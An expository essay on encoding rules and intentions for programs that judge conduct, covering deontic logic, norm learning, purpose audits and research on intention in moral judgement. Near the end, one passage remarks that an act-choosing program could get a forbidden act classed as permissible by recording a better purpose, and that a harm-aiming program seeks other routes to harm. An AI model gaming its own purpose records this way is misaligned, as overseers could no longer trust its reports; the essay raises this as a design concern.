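Logicians give O a meaning by imagining all the ways the world could be and calling at least one of them acceptable. A statement is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. The real world need not be acceptable, so the logic allows for people breaking rules.

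Under these definitions, whatever is not forbidden is permitted, which is why the nurse in case C passes the rule test.

### Triggers, deadlines and sanctions

Most rules apply only in some circumstances, and many give people time to comply. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) represents an obligation by a trigger, a goal and a deadline. Its simulated agents gather apples near a river that slowly fills with dirt. A cleaner that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. The program detects a breach if 20 steps pass after the trigger without the goal being true. A prohibition needs only a set of actions and an effect they must not have. For example, an agent may not move onto a square with apples in another agent's territory.

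Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, add sanctions by chaining duties together with the symbol ⊙, which we can read as "failing that":

drive car ⇒ no damage ⊙ compensate ⊙ foreclosure

A driver must not cause damage. If he does, he must pay compensation, and if he doesn't pay, he faces foreclosure. Each later duty comes into force only when the driver has violated the one before it. The hospital could likewise rule that no one may open a record without authorisation, that anyone who does must report it within a day, and that anyone who doesn't report it must accept a suspension.

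### What should someone do after breaking a rule?

Logicians call the nurse's duty to report herself a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only if she has violated another duty. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot represent such duties properly. His example has four statements:

| | In words | In standard deontic logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O g |
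| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O(g → t) |
| 3 | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → O ¬t |
| 4 | He doesn't go | ¬g |

All four statements could easily be true together. But statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, because in every acceptable world he goes, and he tells them if he goes. Statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to tell them. No acceptable world could satisfy both duties, so an ordinary situation becomes a contradiction in this logic.

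Statements 2 and 3 have different forms, and giving them the same form would make one of them redundant. If we rewrite statement 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from statement 1 alone, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and, in this logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he burns down their house. If we instead rewrite statement 2 as g → O t, it follows just as trivially from statement 4.

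If we instead allowed duties to conflict, a single conflict would make everything both obligatory and forbidden, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out. Its example of a broken promise also has the odd result that you ought to both keep your promise and apologise for breaking it.

The usual repair is a new operator, O(q|p), which means "given p, it is obligatory that q". Instead of dividing worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, we rank them, and O(q|p) is true if q holds in the best worlds where p holds. For Jones, the ranking might be:

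1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and doesn't tell them he is coming.
4. He stays at home after telling them he is coming.

He goes in the best world overall, so he ought to go. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, and in the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't. All of this is compatible with the fact that he stays at home. If we swap the last two worlds, only the third of Chisholm's statements becomes false, so it no longer follows from the others. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) also makes the four statements compatible, with a conditional obligation based on preferences.

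The program still has to derive what Jones should do now from these conditional duties. It could reason from the fact that he isn't going to the conclusion that he ought not to tell them, or from his duty to go to the conclusion that he ought to tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that allowing both without restriction brings back the contradiction. Reasoning from the facts seems right for Jones, but it gives a bad result in an example from 1984, in which Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her at all. If the program takes it as a fact that he will kill her, it concludes that he ought to kill her gently, which in standard deontic logic implies that he ought to kill her.

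The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones restrict this reasoning to facts that are fixed, given what the people involved have decided to do. They also separate what a person ideally ought to do from what that person actually ought to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of these should guide the person. This objection matters more for a program that chooses its own acts than for one that judges past acts, because nobody can undo a breach already in the log. A program that chooses its own acts might treat its decision to break a rule as fixed and then look for the best way to break it.

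*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids the paradox in answer set programming, a way of writing programs as rules and constraints for a solver to satisfy. It represents a norm as a constraint that other conditions can pre-empt, and doesn't draw further conclusions from obligations, so the program never derives that Jones ought to tell his neighbours.

### Exceptions and priorities

A duty that follows a breach and an exception to a rule lead to opposite verdicts on whether the agent did wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) handles both. A manager who hasn't reviewed the budget ought not to submit it, but she has still failed in her duty to review it. Someone who kills a dog while it is attacking a child has done what he ought to do, despite a general rule against killing the dog.

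The nurse in case B needs an exception. We can write one in the logic of Governatori and colleagues, which uses defeasible rules, meaning rules whose conclusions hold unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them. The simplest encoding makes the verdict itself the conclusion:

- r1: open, not authorised ⇒ breach
- r2: open, emergency ⇒ no breach
- r2 > r1 (the second rule is stronger)

To prove a conclusion that is not already among the facts, the program needs a supporting rule whose conditions all hold. For every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, the program must also show either that one of the rule's conditions fails or that a stronger rule defeats it.

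In case B the facts are that the nurse opened the record, that she had no authorisation and that there was an emergency. The program reasons as follows:

1. It tries to prove a breach. The conditions of r1 hold, but so do those of r2, and no rule on the side of a breach is stronger than r2. The proof fails.
2. It tries to prove that there was no breach. The conditions of r2 hold. Those of r1 hold too, but r2 is stronger. The proof succeeds, and the nurse passes the rule test.

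Without the priority, both proofs would fail and the program would reach no verdict. In case D there is no emergency, so r2 doesn't apply and the program proves a breach. It would also prove a breach against a nurse who faced a real emergency that nobody recorded.

The hospital can add more exceptions without rewriting the old rules. For example, it could let patients seal their records even in emergencies by adding "r3: open, sealed ⇒ breach" and making r3 stronger than r2. If the record in case B is sealed, the verdict then becomes a breach. Governatori and colleagues show that their method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. Deciding which rule should be stronger is the hard part, and the logic takes that decision as an input.

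### Learning rules by watching people

A program has to infer unwritten rules from what people do. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) gives the example of a foreign cafeteria with no signs, where someone carries her tray to a rack at the far end of the room. She may be following a rule or may just like tidying up.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the program starts with a 10% belief that there is a rule that diners must return their trays. It assumes that 90% of diners would return their trays if there were a rule and 30% would do so anyway. Each returned tray then triples the odds of a rule, so three of them raise the program's belief to 75%. If a fourth diner leaves her tray behind, its belief falls to 30%. If a stranger then tells her off, which the program assumes is ten times as likely if there is a rule, its belief rises to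 81%.

Much depends on the 30% figure. If nearly everyone enjoyed returning trays, the program would learn almost nothing from seeing people do it. The best evidence of a rule is therefore behaviour that inconveniences the people doing it, especially when their tastes differ, and complaints from onlookers who have nothing to gain. The program could still mistake a taste that all the diners happened to share for a rule, because it treats desires as individual and only rules as shared.

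Tan and Ong tested whether people reason this way by giving 200 Americans two stories, one about a tray left in a restaurant and one about litter. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after someone violated it, and more likely again after a witness objected. Tan and Ong favour a model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do. In the litter story, its predictions correlated with average judgements at 0.93, compared with 0.77 for a model with only desires. In the tray story, both models' correlations were 0.944, and two other models with norms did better. Tan and Ong note that many participants were certain of the norms before they saw anyone act, which made it harder to detect learning from compliance.

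Oldenburg and Tan built a learner for their world of apples and rivers. It assumes that the other agents pursue their own rewards while following a shared set of norms. For each of 68 possible norms, it works out how likely the others' moves would be if that norm were in force, and updates its belief that the norm is in force. In the main experiment, it watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of these norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn norms by trial and error can need millions.

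However, the learner also adopted many norms that the others weren't following. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. Some of the false ones were stricter or looser versions of real ones. Others came from coincidence. For example, the river never became more than 55% dirty, because agents kept cleaning it, so the learner concluded that it was forbidden to move when the river was dirtier than that. The learner was also too unsure of a real norm, a farmer's duty to pay its cleaner. Its confidence in that duty averaged only 0.4, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed.

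These errors would matter a lot if the program judged others. A hospital program that had never seen a nurse open a record at 3 a.m. might treat the first nurse who does as a rule-breaker. The experiments also left out punishment and complaints, which Tan and Ong's results suggest are useful evidence.

When Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with new ones, prohibitions passed easily between generations but obligations often died out. Groups that started without shared norms also came to agree on some, but many of these served no purpose, so a rule that everyone follows may not be worth enforcing.

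### Rules about aims

The emergency exception has a gap, because a nurse who looks for gossip while an emergency happens to be under way also satisfies r2. To exclude her, the hospital would have to make the exception require an aim of dealing with the emergency, much as criminal law requires a guilty mind for its offences.

A false statement is fraud only if the speaker means to deceive, and a shot that misses is attempted murder only if the shooter meant to kill. Privacy law often limits the purposes for which organisations may use data. A 1995 European directive required them to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Under HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, hospitals may use records without the patient's authorisation only for listed purposes such as treatment and billing.

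Many systems don't define what a purpose is. Someone labels each action, job or piece of data with a purpose, and the program checks that the labels match. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) criticises treating purposes as mere names, and its framework also checks whether a user can still achieve the purpose for which she accessed the data. That check wouldn't stop the nurse in case C, who can say "treatment" and then treat the patient. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a program that automatically checks conditions about time against a log, but leaves conditions about purposes and beliefs to other means.

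### Auditing a purpose by planning

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) gave the first formal account of when a sequence of actions is for a purpose. It defines an action as being for a purpose if the action is part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible. The action need not succeed, or be the only way to succeed. For example, if a doctor could reach a diagnosis by either consulting a specialist or ordering a scan, and she consults the specialist, the consultation is for the purpose of diagnosis. But if she could drop the consultation without making her plan any worse, it is redundant and so is not for that purpose.

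In the main example, a doctor takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends it to a private practice he owns. The hospital allows this only for treatment, but he may be doing it for profit. The auditor builds a Markov decision process, a model of the doctor's possible situations and actions, the probable results of those actions, and how much each action serves a given purpose. Here the purpose is treatment, and a diagnosis is worth 12. There is a 90% chance that the doctor can diagnose the patient directly from the X-ray. Otherwise he has to send it away, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time.

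The model discounts later rewards. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9:

- If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing now is worth 12, while sending it away first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. A doctor who cared only about treatment would not send it.
- If the X-ray is unclear, sending it away is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, while not sending it is worth nothing. A doctor who cared only about treatment would send it.

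The AUDIT algorithm compares each logged action with the best one available. It reports a mismatch if an action was impossible in the model, worse than the best alternative or redundant. If the doctor sent away a clear X-ray, AUDIT finds that he wasn't planning solely for treatment and so broke the rule.

If the doctor sent away an unclear one, the audit is inconclusive. Someone who cared only about profit would have done the same, and an auditor cannot tell from the log which plan the doctor had. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed a rule of this kind.

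A rule can also forbid one purpose without restricting others, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of emails for marketing. Logs that don't fit the forbidden purpose then clear the person under audit, because they show that she wasn't planning for it. To save work, Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only logs that fit a forbidden purpose and don't fit an allowed one.

They also checked whether their definition matches what people mean by "purpose". In a survey, 187 people read about a hospital worker who shared a patient's record with a specialist, under a policy that allowed this only for treatment. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said that he had obeyed the policy. When he planned only to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said that he had not. This is good evidence that people judge whether someone obeyed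 such a rule by his plan and not by the result. But the stories stated the worker's plan, which may have encouraged people to think about plans. A real auditor has to infer the plan.

### Can the audit catch the nurse in case C?

Suppose the hospital now allows staff to open records only for treatment. The nurse in case C breaks this rule, because she opened the record to find gossip. Whether AUDIT can detect this depends on what else she needed from the record.

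Say that giving the right dose of a drug is worth 10, guessing the dose is worth 6 on average, and each step of delay again multiplies a reward by 0.9. If the nurse doesn't know the dose, opening the record first is worth 9, so a nurse who cared only about treatment would open it, and the audit is inconclusive. If she already knows the dose and has no other medical reason to look, opening the record reduces the value of treatment from 10 to 9, and AUDIT reports a breach. It would also report a breach if she opened the record after the patient's treatment had ended. Neither report would show that she was looking for gossip.

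The counterfactual test in the previous section checks whether this nurse would have opened the record if it had contained no gossip. AUDIT checks whether someone who cared only about treatment would have opened it. This is easier to determine, because the auditor needs a model of treatment and not of the nurse's own values, but she passes whenever treatment gives her a good excuse. Tschantz and colleagues take some comfort that a person who passes is at least "doing the right things", even if for the wrong reasons. This is less reassuring in case C, where the nurse goes on to sell what she read. The hospital would need a record of the sale to catch her.

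AUDIT can also flag innocent people. It assumes that staff plan perfectly, so a tired nurse who opens a record she doesn't need looks the same as one who is snooping. Tschantz and colleagues admit that this standard is unrealistically high for humans. The auditor also has to build the model, and large models are slow to solve. On a laptop of the time, an audit took up to 27 seconds with 1,088 possible situations and up to 70 minutes with 16,250.

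One way around these problems is to run the audit in advance and turn the results into simpler rules. Tschantz and colleagues did this for a regional store of medical records, where a doctor can spend time either reading a patient's record or studying medicine. When the chance of seeing the patient was 1 in 10,000, reading the record counted as treatment only if it would improve that patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. Managers could therefore forbid doctors from reading a stranger's record unless they have reason to expect to see that patient. Staff can follow this rule and a program can check it without anyone working out what a doctor was trying to do.

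Mixed purposes remain difficult to handle. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) point out in an earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, that most people pursue several purposes at once and that one plan can contain actions for different purposes. For example, a nurse may open a record both to check a dose and to look for gossip. She would have opened it to check the dose anyway, so AUDIT cannot detect a violation, even if the hospital's rule requires treatment to be her only purpose.

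## When intention and rule disagree, which settles the verdict?

The rule test and the intention test can disagree in at least five ways. Suppose again that the hospital's only rule is that nobody may open a record without authorisation.

| Disagreement | Example | Rule test | Intention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental violation | A nurse mistypes a number and opens a stranger's record | Fail | Pass |
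| Justified violation | A nurse opens an unauthorised record in an emergency (case B) | Fail | Pass |
| Failed attempt | A nurse after gossip opens a record she thinks is off limits, but a manager authorised her that morning | Pass | Fail |
| Bad aim within the rules | A nurse opens an authorised record to find gossip to sell (case C) | Pass | Fail |
| Exploited wording | A nurse after gossip has a colleague open the record and reads it over his shoulder | Pass | Fail |

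A judge who knew only the two test results could not tell an accident from an emergency, so the judge also needs to know what each nurse believed. The nurse who mistypes doesn't know she is breaking the rule, while the nurse in case B breaks it knowingly. For the nurse who reads over a colleague's shoulder, the judge needs to know what the hospital wanted the rule to achieve, because that nurse has done what the rule was meant to prevent.

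When intention and rule disagree, people sometimes judge by intention and sometimes by the rule, depending on whether they are asked about wrongness or blame, what kind of rule it is, and where they live.

### Accidents and failed attempts

Hal and Peter get drunk in the same bar and drive home on icy roads. Hal hits a tree, but Peter hits and kills a girl. Cushman (2008) reports in *Crime and punishment* that in Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Both men broke the same rule in the same state of mind, and the outcomes differed only by luck.

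To find out how much luck matters, psychologists vary what an agent believes separately from what happens. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind*, did this with short stories while scanning their readers' brains. In a story of this kind, Grace puts white powder in a co-worker's coffee. The four versions vary whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and which it really is. Readers condemned agents who believed they were doing harm, even when no harm followed, but they did not fully excuse accidents. Young (2011) reports that people judge an accidental poisoning "somewhat morally forbidden" and blame Grace a little for it, though her intention was the same as in the version where she correctly believed the powder was sugar.

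In the scans, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in thinking about other people's beliefs, responded most strongly to failed attempts. This makes sense if readers rely most on an agent's beliefs when there is no harm to judge her by.

Cushman went further and separated what the agent believed from what she wanted. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she thinks the heat will burn his hand, whether she wants to burn it, and whether it is burned. Cushman wrote eight versions of each of eight stories and gave every volunteer one version of each. Each of four groups of 160 people answered a different question. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

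| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected judgements of wrongness or permissibility, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. A program that predicts human verdicts must therefore account for which of these judgements people were asked to make.

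The volunteers also gave more weight to Jenny's beliefs than to her wishes. Cushman points out that someone who serves a guest a cake she believes is poisoned does wrong even if she doesn't want to hurt anyone. She does not do wrong if she merely hopes the cake is poisoned and has no reason to think so. An intention test that looked only for aims would clear someone who expects the poisoning but doesn't want it, so it would miss much of what influenced the volunteers' judgments.

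The percentages shouldn't become weights in a program, though. They depend on how large Cushman made each contrast. The stories involved injuries such as a burned hand or a broken ankle, and outcomes might have explained more if some victims had died. Cushman also asked about completed acts and used sliding scales, and Malle suspects that this design blurs the difference between permissibility and wrongness.

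In a further experiment, Jenny tries to burn her partner's hand but fails because he lets go of the hot metal. In the original version he is unharmed. In the new version he then picks up a different piece of hot metal and burns himself. Jenny did and wanted the same thing in both versions, but people blamed her less, and wanted to punish her less, when he burned himself. Their ratings of wrongness fell only slightly.

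Cushman explains this with two competing mental processes. One starts from a harm and traces it to whoever caused it, and the other starts from an act and assesses the agent's state of mind. When the partner burns himself, people find that Jenny didn't cause the harm, so they judge her less harshly for her state of mind. When nobody is hurt, there is no harm to trace, so people judge her only on her state of mind. Cushman predicted the result from this explanation, but the comparison is between different groups of volunteers in separate experiments.

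Bad outcomes can also change what people think about the agent's state of mind. In experiments that Kupfer and colleagues review, people inferred more carelessness when a harm was severe, but they also chose harsher punishments for severe harms even after the researchers controlled for that inference. If the nurse who mistyped a number caused a scandal, people would probably decide that she should have checked the number, and then punish her more for the scandal itself.

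Distraction makes adults judge accidents more harshly, but not failed attempts. Martin, Buon and Cushman (2021), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent‐Based Moral Judgment*, found that it shifts adults' judgments towards outcomes in the same ways that young children's judgments differ from older children's. Excusing an accident takes effort because it means overriding a reaction to a visible harm, while condemning a failed attempt involves no such conflict. Kupfer and colleagues report that people between about 60 and 90 also condemn accidents more than younger adults do. So anyone who trains a program on verdicts from hurried or older volunteers can expect a bias against people who cause accidents, and collecting more verdicts from the same volunteers won't remove it.

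### Can breaking a rule be right?

In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006), Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon showed that people can judge that an act broke a moral rule without judging it wrong all things considered. They also studied why people accept some ways of sacrificing one person to save five and reject others. To test the popular explanation that the rejected ways are more upsetting, they wrote versions with little emotional force. In one, a girl whose mother has forbidden her to break any teacups can save five of them from a toy truck only by throwing another teacup at it. People still judged the two kinds of sacrifice differently.

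Nichols and Mallon conclude that the overall verdict depends on rules, emotions, and costs and benefits. The nurse in case B can therefore fail the rule test and still have done the right thing. A program with a single output must omit one of those facts, unless somebody has already written an exception for emergencies.

The excuse of necessity also seems to be common across cultures. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small traditional ones such as hunter-gatherers and herders. In one story, a man strikes someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire, and in another he strikes an attacker. In nearly every society, people judged these blows far more leniently than an ordinary assault, and often as neutral. The odds of a harsher judgement were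 25 times as high for the other assaults in the set, which included blows struck by mistake or by someone with a history of mental illness.

Those other excuses were much less widely accepted. Wrongly believing that he was breaking up a fight helped the man a lot in Los Angeles but made no difference in Yasawa, in the Pacific. One possible reason is that people can see a fire but not another man's mistaken belief. No society excused a man because he sincerely believed that hitting the weak was good for them.

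### How much do intentions count elsewhere?

Barrett and colleagues also varied the agent's intention directly. Each participant heard four stories, about a blow, a theft, a poisoned village well and a forbidden food. The agent acted on purpose in one story and by accident in another. In the other two, he had either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Across all ten societies, the odds of a one-point harsher judgement were five times as high when the agent acted on purpose or had a motive.

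But the effect varied a lot around this average. It was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community, and there was no significant overall effect in Yasawa or among the Himba. It also depended on the offence. Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft, by seven for poisoning and by only about 1.5 for the forbidden food.

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber complains of "many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses" in the study. The samples are small for some of its claims. With about 32 people per society, only about eight in each would have judged an intentional theft, for example. The study as a whole gives good reason to doubt that everyone weighs intentions as Californians do, but it doesn't show precisely how the Himba judge thieves.

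People may also understand intentions and still set them aside. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They expect catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But Astuti and Bloch also studied how these people reason, and found that they understood the role of intention, even in incest. Besides asking who was to blame, they were considering a separate and more troubling question about what incest would mean for their society. A researcher who recorded only the punishments might wrongly conclude that they ignored intentions.

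The small effect for forbidden food is part of a longer dispute about purity rules, which cover things like bodily fluids, diet and sex. In experiments from 2011, people judged it much less wrong to poison a colleague's coffee by accident than on purpose, but only slightly less wrong to rinse one's mouth with urine by accident. Critics replied that the urine story was also weirder and less serious, and that it harmed no one else. When Kupfer and others compared better-matched acts, such as farting in a full lift and pressing all its buttons before getting out, they found no significant difference between purity and harm in how much intention mattered.

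Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, repeated that experiment with 234 people and found a small difference. When they reanalysed the original data with a statistical model designed for rating scales, that result also became significant. So an innocent intention probably excuses slightly less when the rule concerns purity, but the early experiments exaggerated the difference. This evidence doesn't justify building a program with a wholly separate way of judging violations of purity rules.

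### Bad aims and loopholes

When an act is acceptable but the aim behind it isn't, people often approve of the act but think worse of the person. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people disapproved of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they thought the killing was right. In another, people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they considered neither request wrong. Similarly, people might say that the nurse in case C was allowed to open the file but that the hospital should never trust her again.

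Loopholes are harder to classify. A child who is told to "put the tablet down" can lay it on the table and keep playing, knowingly following the words while defeating their purpose. Bridgers, Taliaferro and colleagues (2025), in *Loopholes*, found that adults reliably distinguish loopholes from both obedience and disobedience. Adults expect them most when someone's goals conflict with another person's and open refusal would have bad consequences.

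In *Learning Loopholes* (2025), a set of four studies with 723 participants, Bridgers, Parece and colleagues found that children start using loopholes at about five or six. Children also expected a loophole to get them into less trouble than refusing. This is a prediction about punishment, so it doesn't show whether children think loopholes are less wrong.

Neither the rule test nor the intention test can detect a loophole by itself. If a child exploits a loophole to keep playing, he passes a rule test that uses only the words he heard. He also passes the intention test, because wanting to keep playing is harmless. To detect the loophole, a program has to infer what the rule-maker intended and compare that with what the child did.

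### When a verdict changes the intention

A pipeline that infers an agent's intention before judging the act assumes that the inference doesn't depend on the judgement. The side-effect effect, which Joshua Knobe reported in 2003, casts doubt on that assumption for human judges. In his story, a company chairman approves a new programme to raise profits, knowing that it will also harm the environment and saying that he doesn't care. In this version, 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

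Under the counterfactual test, the effect on the environment is a side effect in both the good and the bad version, because the chairman would still approve the programme for the profits if the effect were removed.

A program that learns to detect intention from people's answers can count harm twice. Suppose it estimates the probability that an act was intentional and multiplies this by the harm to score blame. Trained on Knobe's results, it would use a probability of about 0.82 for the harmful programme. If we treat the helpful version as the baseline, an estimate that ignored the harm would be 0.23. The harm therefore more than triples the chairman's score before the program multiplies by it.

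Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the problem down as a graph. The theory of dyadic morality holds that people understand every wrong as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. In an ordinary causal model of this idea, intention and suffering both feed into the verdict, and neither depends on the other. To reproduce the side-effect effect, Varshney adds an arrow from suffering back to intention:

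inferred intention = g(whether the outcome is good or bad, initial estimate of intention)

where g gives a higher value when the outcome is bad. With this arrow and another that links intention to vulnerability, the graph no longer represents only what causes what. It also represents what observers take as evidence. Varshney is putting an existing theory into mathematics and offers no new experiments, but the arrow does show where a pipeline that runs in one direction would go wrong.

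Other inputs to the pipeline have the same problem. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a driver speeds and causes an accident. People thought he had a worse state of mind, such as greater recklessness, if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Judgements of cause can shift too. In an experiment in Knobe and Ben Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and later none are left. Only the assistant was allowed to take one. People tended to say the professor caused the shortage, though both had done the same thing. If people supply the causal links for an influence diagram, the rules in force may already have affected those links.

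Moral verdicts influence judgements of intention, but there is also evidence for the usual order, in which judgements of intention influence moral verdicts. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge harm used as a means more severely than harm that is a side effect, mainly because they see the means as more intentional. They also found that people make the same distinction in stories with no moral content.

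Richard Holton (2010), in *Norms and the Knobe Effect*, suggests that people may not be making a mistake. Someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but someone who complies with a norm does so intentionally only if the norm guided him. The chairman knew he was breaking a norm of protecting the environment, while in the other version he just happened to do what it required. If Holton is right, people who say "intentionally" are partly reporting the result of a rule test. A program that needs the agent's aims should therefore ask people what he was trying to achieve, rather than whether he acted intentionally.

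### Should aims affect what someone may do?

Experiments can show that people consider aims when they judge an act, but they can't show whether people should. In *Self-Defense* (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that aims have no bearing on permissibility. She imagines a wartime pilot, ordered to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, who asks whether he may do it. She thinks it would be absurd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend when he dropped the bombs, because he needs to know about the factory, the children and the war, not his own state of mind.

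In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants his sick wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison. Unknown to him, it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may certainly give it to her. She thinks those who disagree have confused whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad.

Scanlon also separates what someone may do from how well she decided. He adds that an agent's reasons affect the meaning of her act, which is its significance for her relations with other people. If a patient learns that a nurse read his file to sell it, he has reason to stop trusting her, even if she also gave him excellent care. Scanlon thinks blame is about that change in the relationship. He accepts that meaning sometimes affects permissibility, as it can in racial discrimination, but thinks such cases need a special explanation.

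Defenders of intention can reply that it isn't absurd to ask the pilot about his aims, because they shape what he will do next. A pilot who wants to destroy the hospital will turn round and try again if he misses it. That is true, but Scanlon already grants that aims help us predict what will follow. He would say that the second attack is what we should forbid.

Matthew Hanser (2005), in *Permissibility and Practical Inference*, thinks that Thomson is judging the wrong thing. People act for reasons, and we should assess the act together with its reason. On this view, Alfred would act impermissibly if he gave his wife the medicine to kill her, though someone else could permissibly give it to cure her. This fits the feeling that Alfred does something wrong, but it isn't much use as advice, because his wife needs the medicine and he can't acquire a better reason just by deciding to have one.

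William FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, Intentions, and Moral Permissibility*, concedes more. He holds that an act is permissible if it has an adequate justification that doesn't involve aiming at the harm. The pilot may drop the bombs if destroying the factory justifies it, whatever he secretly hopes. On this view, intention still helps sort good justifications from bad ones, but the agent's actual state of mind doesn't affect whether the act is permissible. The AUDIT algorithm of Tschantz and colleagues is similar in that it doesn't require information about what the doctor was really pursuing.

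Thomson's examples seem convincing when there is a good reason to do the act regardless of the agent's aim. They are weaker when the aim helps determine what kind of act it is, as in Lillehammer's example of telling an embarrassing truth to humiliate someone. Lying is another case, because a false statement made without intent to deceive is normally a mistake.

In case B, both sides can agree that the nurse may open the record, because there is an emergency and she is responding to it. They disagree if she opens it to find gossip and has no idea that the patient is in danger. On Thomson's view, she then does something permissible for a bad reason. English judges took a stricter line in *R v Dadson* in 1850. A constable had shot a fleeing wood thief, which the law allowed only if the thief was a felon. The thief's earlier convictions made him one, but the constable didn't know about them,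 and the court upheld the constable's conviction.

In Case C, suppose that the nurse is the only one on duty and the patient needs a drug whose dose is in the record. It would be perverse to forbid her to open it because she also hopes to find gossip. She should open it, treat the patient and sell nothing. If nobody needs the record, Scanlon, like Hanser, can object to her opening it, because she is likely to sell what she finds. They therefore disagree over a narrower case, in which opening the record does some good and the nurse's plan will fail, perhaps because her buyer has just been arrested. Scanlon would allow the act and blame the nurse, while Hanser would say that she acts impermissibly if she opens the record for the gossip.

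Thomson's argument is strongest when applied to a program that must choose an act. The program has to determine whether the patient is in danger and what the hospital's rules allow, and checking its own goals helps with neither. Letting the answer depend on a record of those goals could even be dangerous, because the program might get a forbidden act classed as permissible by recording a better purpose. But designers still have reason to control what the program aims at, since a program that aims at harm will search for another way to cause it when the first one fails. They can do this by restricting its plans, whether or not they think intentions affect permissibility.

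A program that judges others can wait for evidence about their aims and report on the act and the agent separately. If Thomson is right, it doesn't have to infer the nurse's aim in case C to decide whether she was allowed to open the file, only to decide how much to blame her. If Hanser is right, it has to infer her aim before it can answer either question, and when the evidence is unclear it should leave both open.

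The human data don't show which view is right. In Cushman's experiment, the agent's beliefs and desires together explained 84% of the variation in ratings of whether an act was permissible. Thomson could reply that the volunteers were judging the agent rather than the act, which their task made easy because the act was over and they knew everything about her state of mind. The experiments on character show that people can judge the agent and the act separately, but not that these volunteers did. A better test would be to tell people that Alfred's powder is a cure, then ask some of them before he gives it to his wife whether he may, and others afterwards whether he did wrong.

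Even if the first group said yes and the second said that he did wrong, Hanser could still argue that the second group had noticed something important. And even if Thomson won the argument, intentions would still matter to a program built to predict human verdicts. The 2015 trolley model gave intention most of the weight in predicting what people call permissible, and such a program has to match people's judgments even where a philosopher thinks they are confused.

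## How can a program apply the doctrine of double effect?

The doctrine of double effect is the oldest explicit attempt to combine a rule about acts with a test of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas. In the thirteenth century he argued that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if:

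- the act itself is good or at least indifferent;
- he intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a "proportionately grave reason" for allowing the bad effect.

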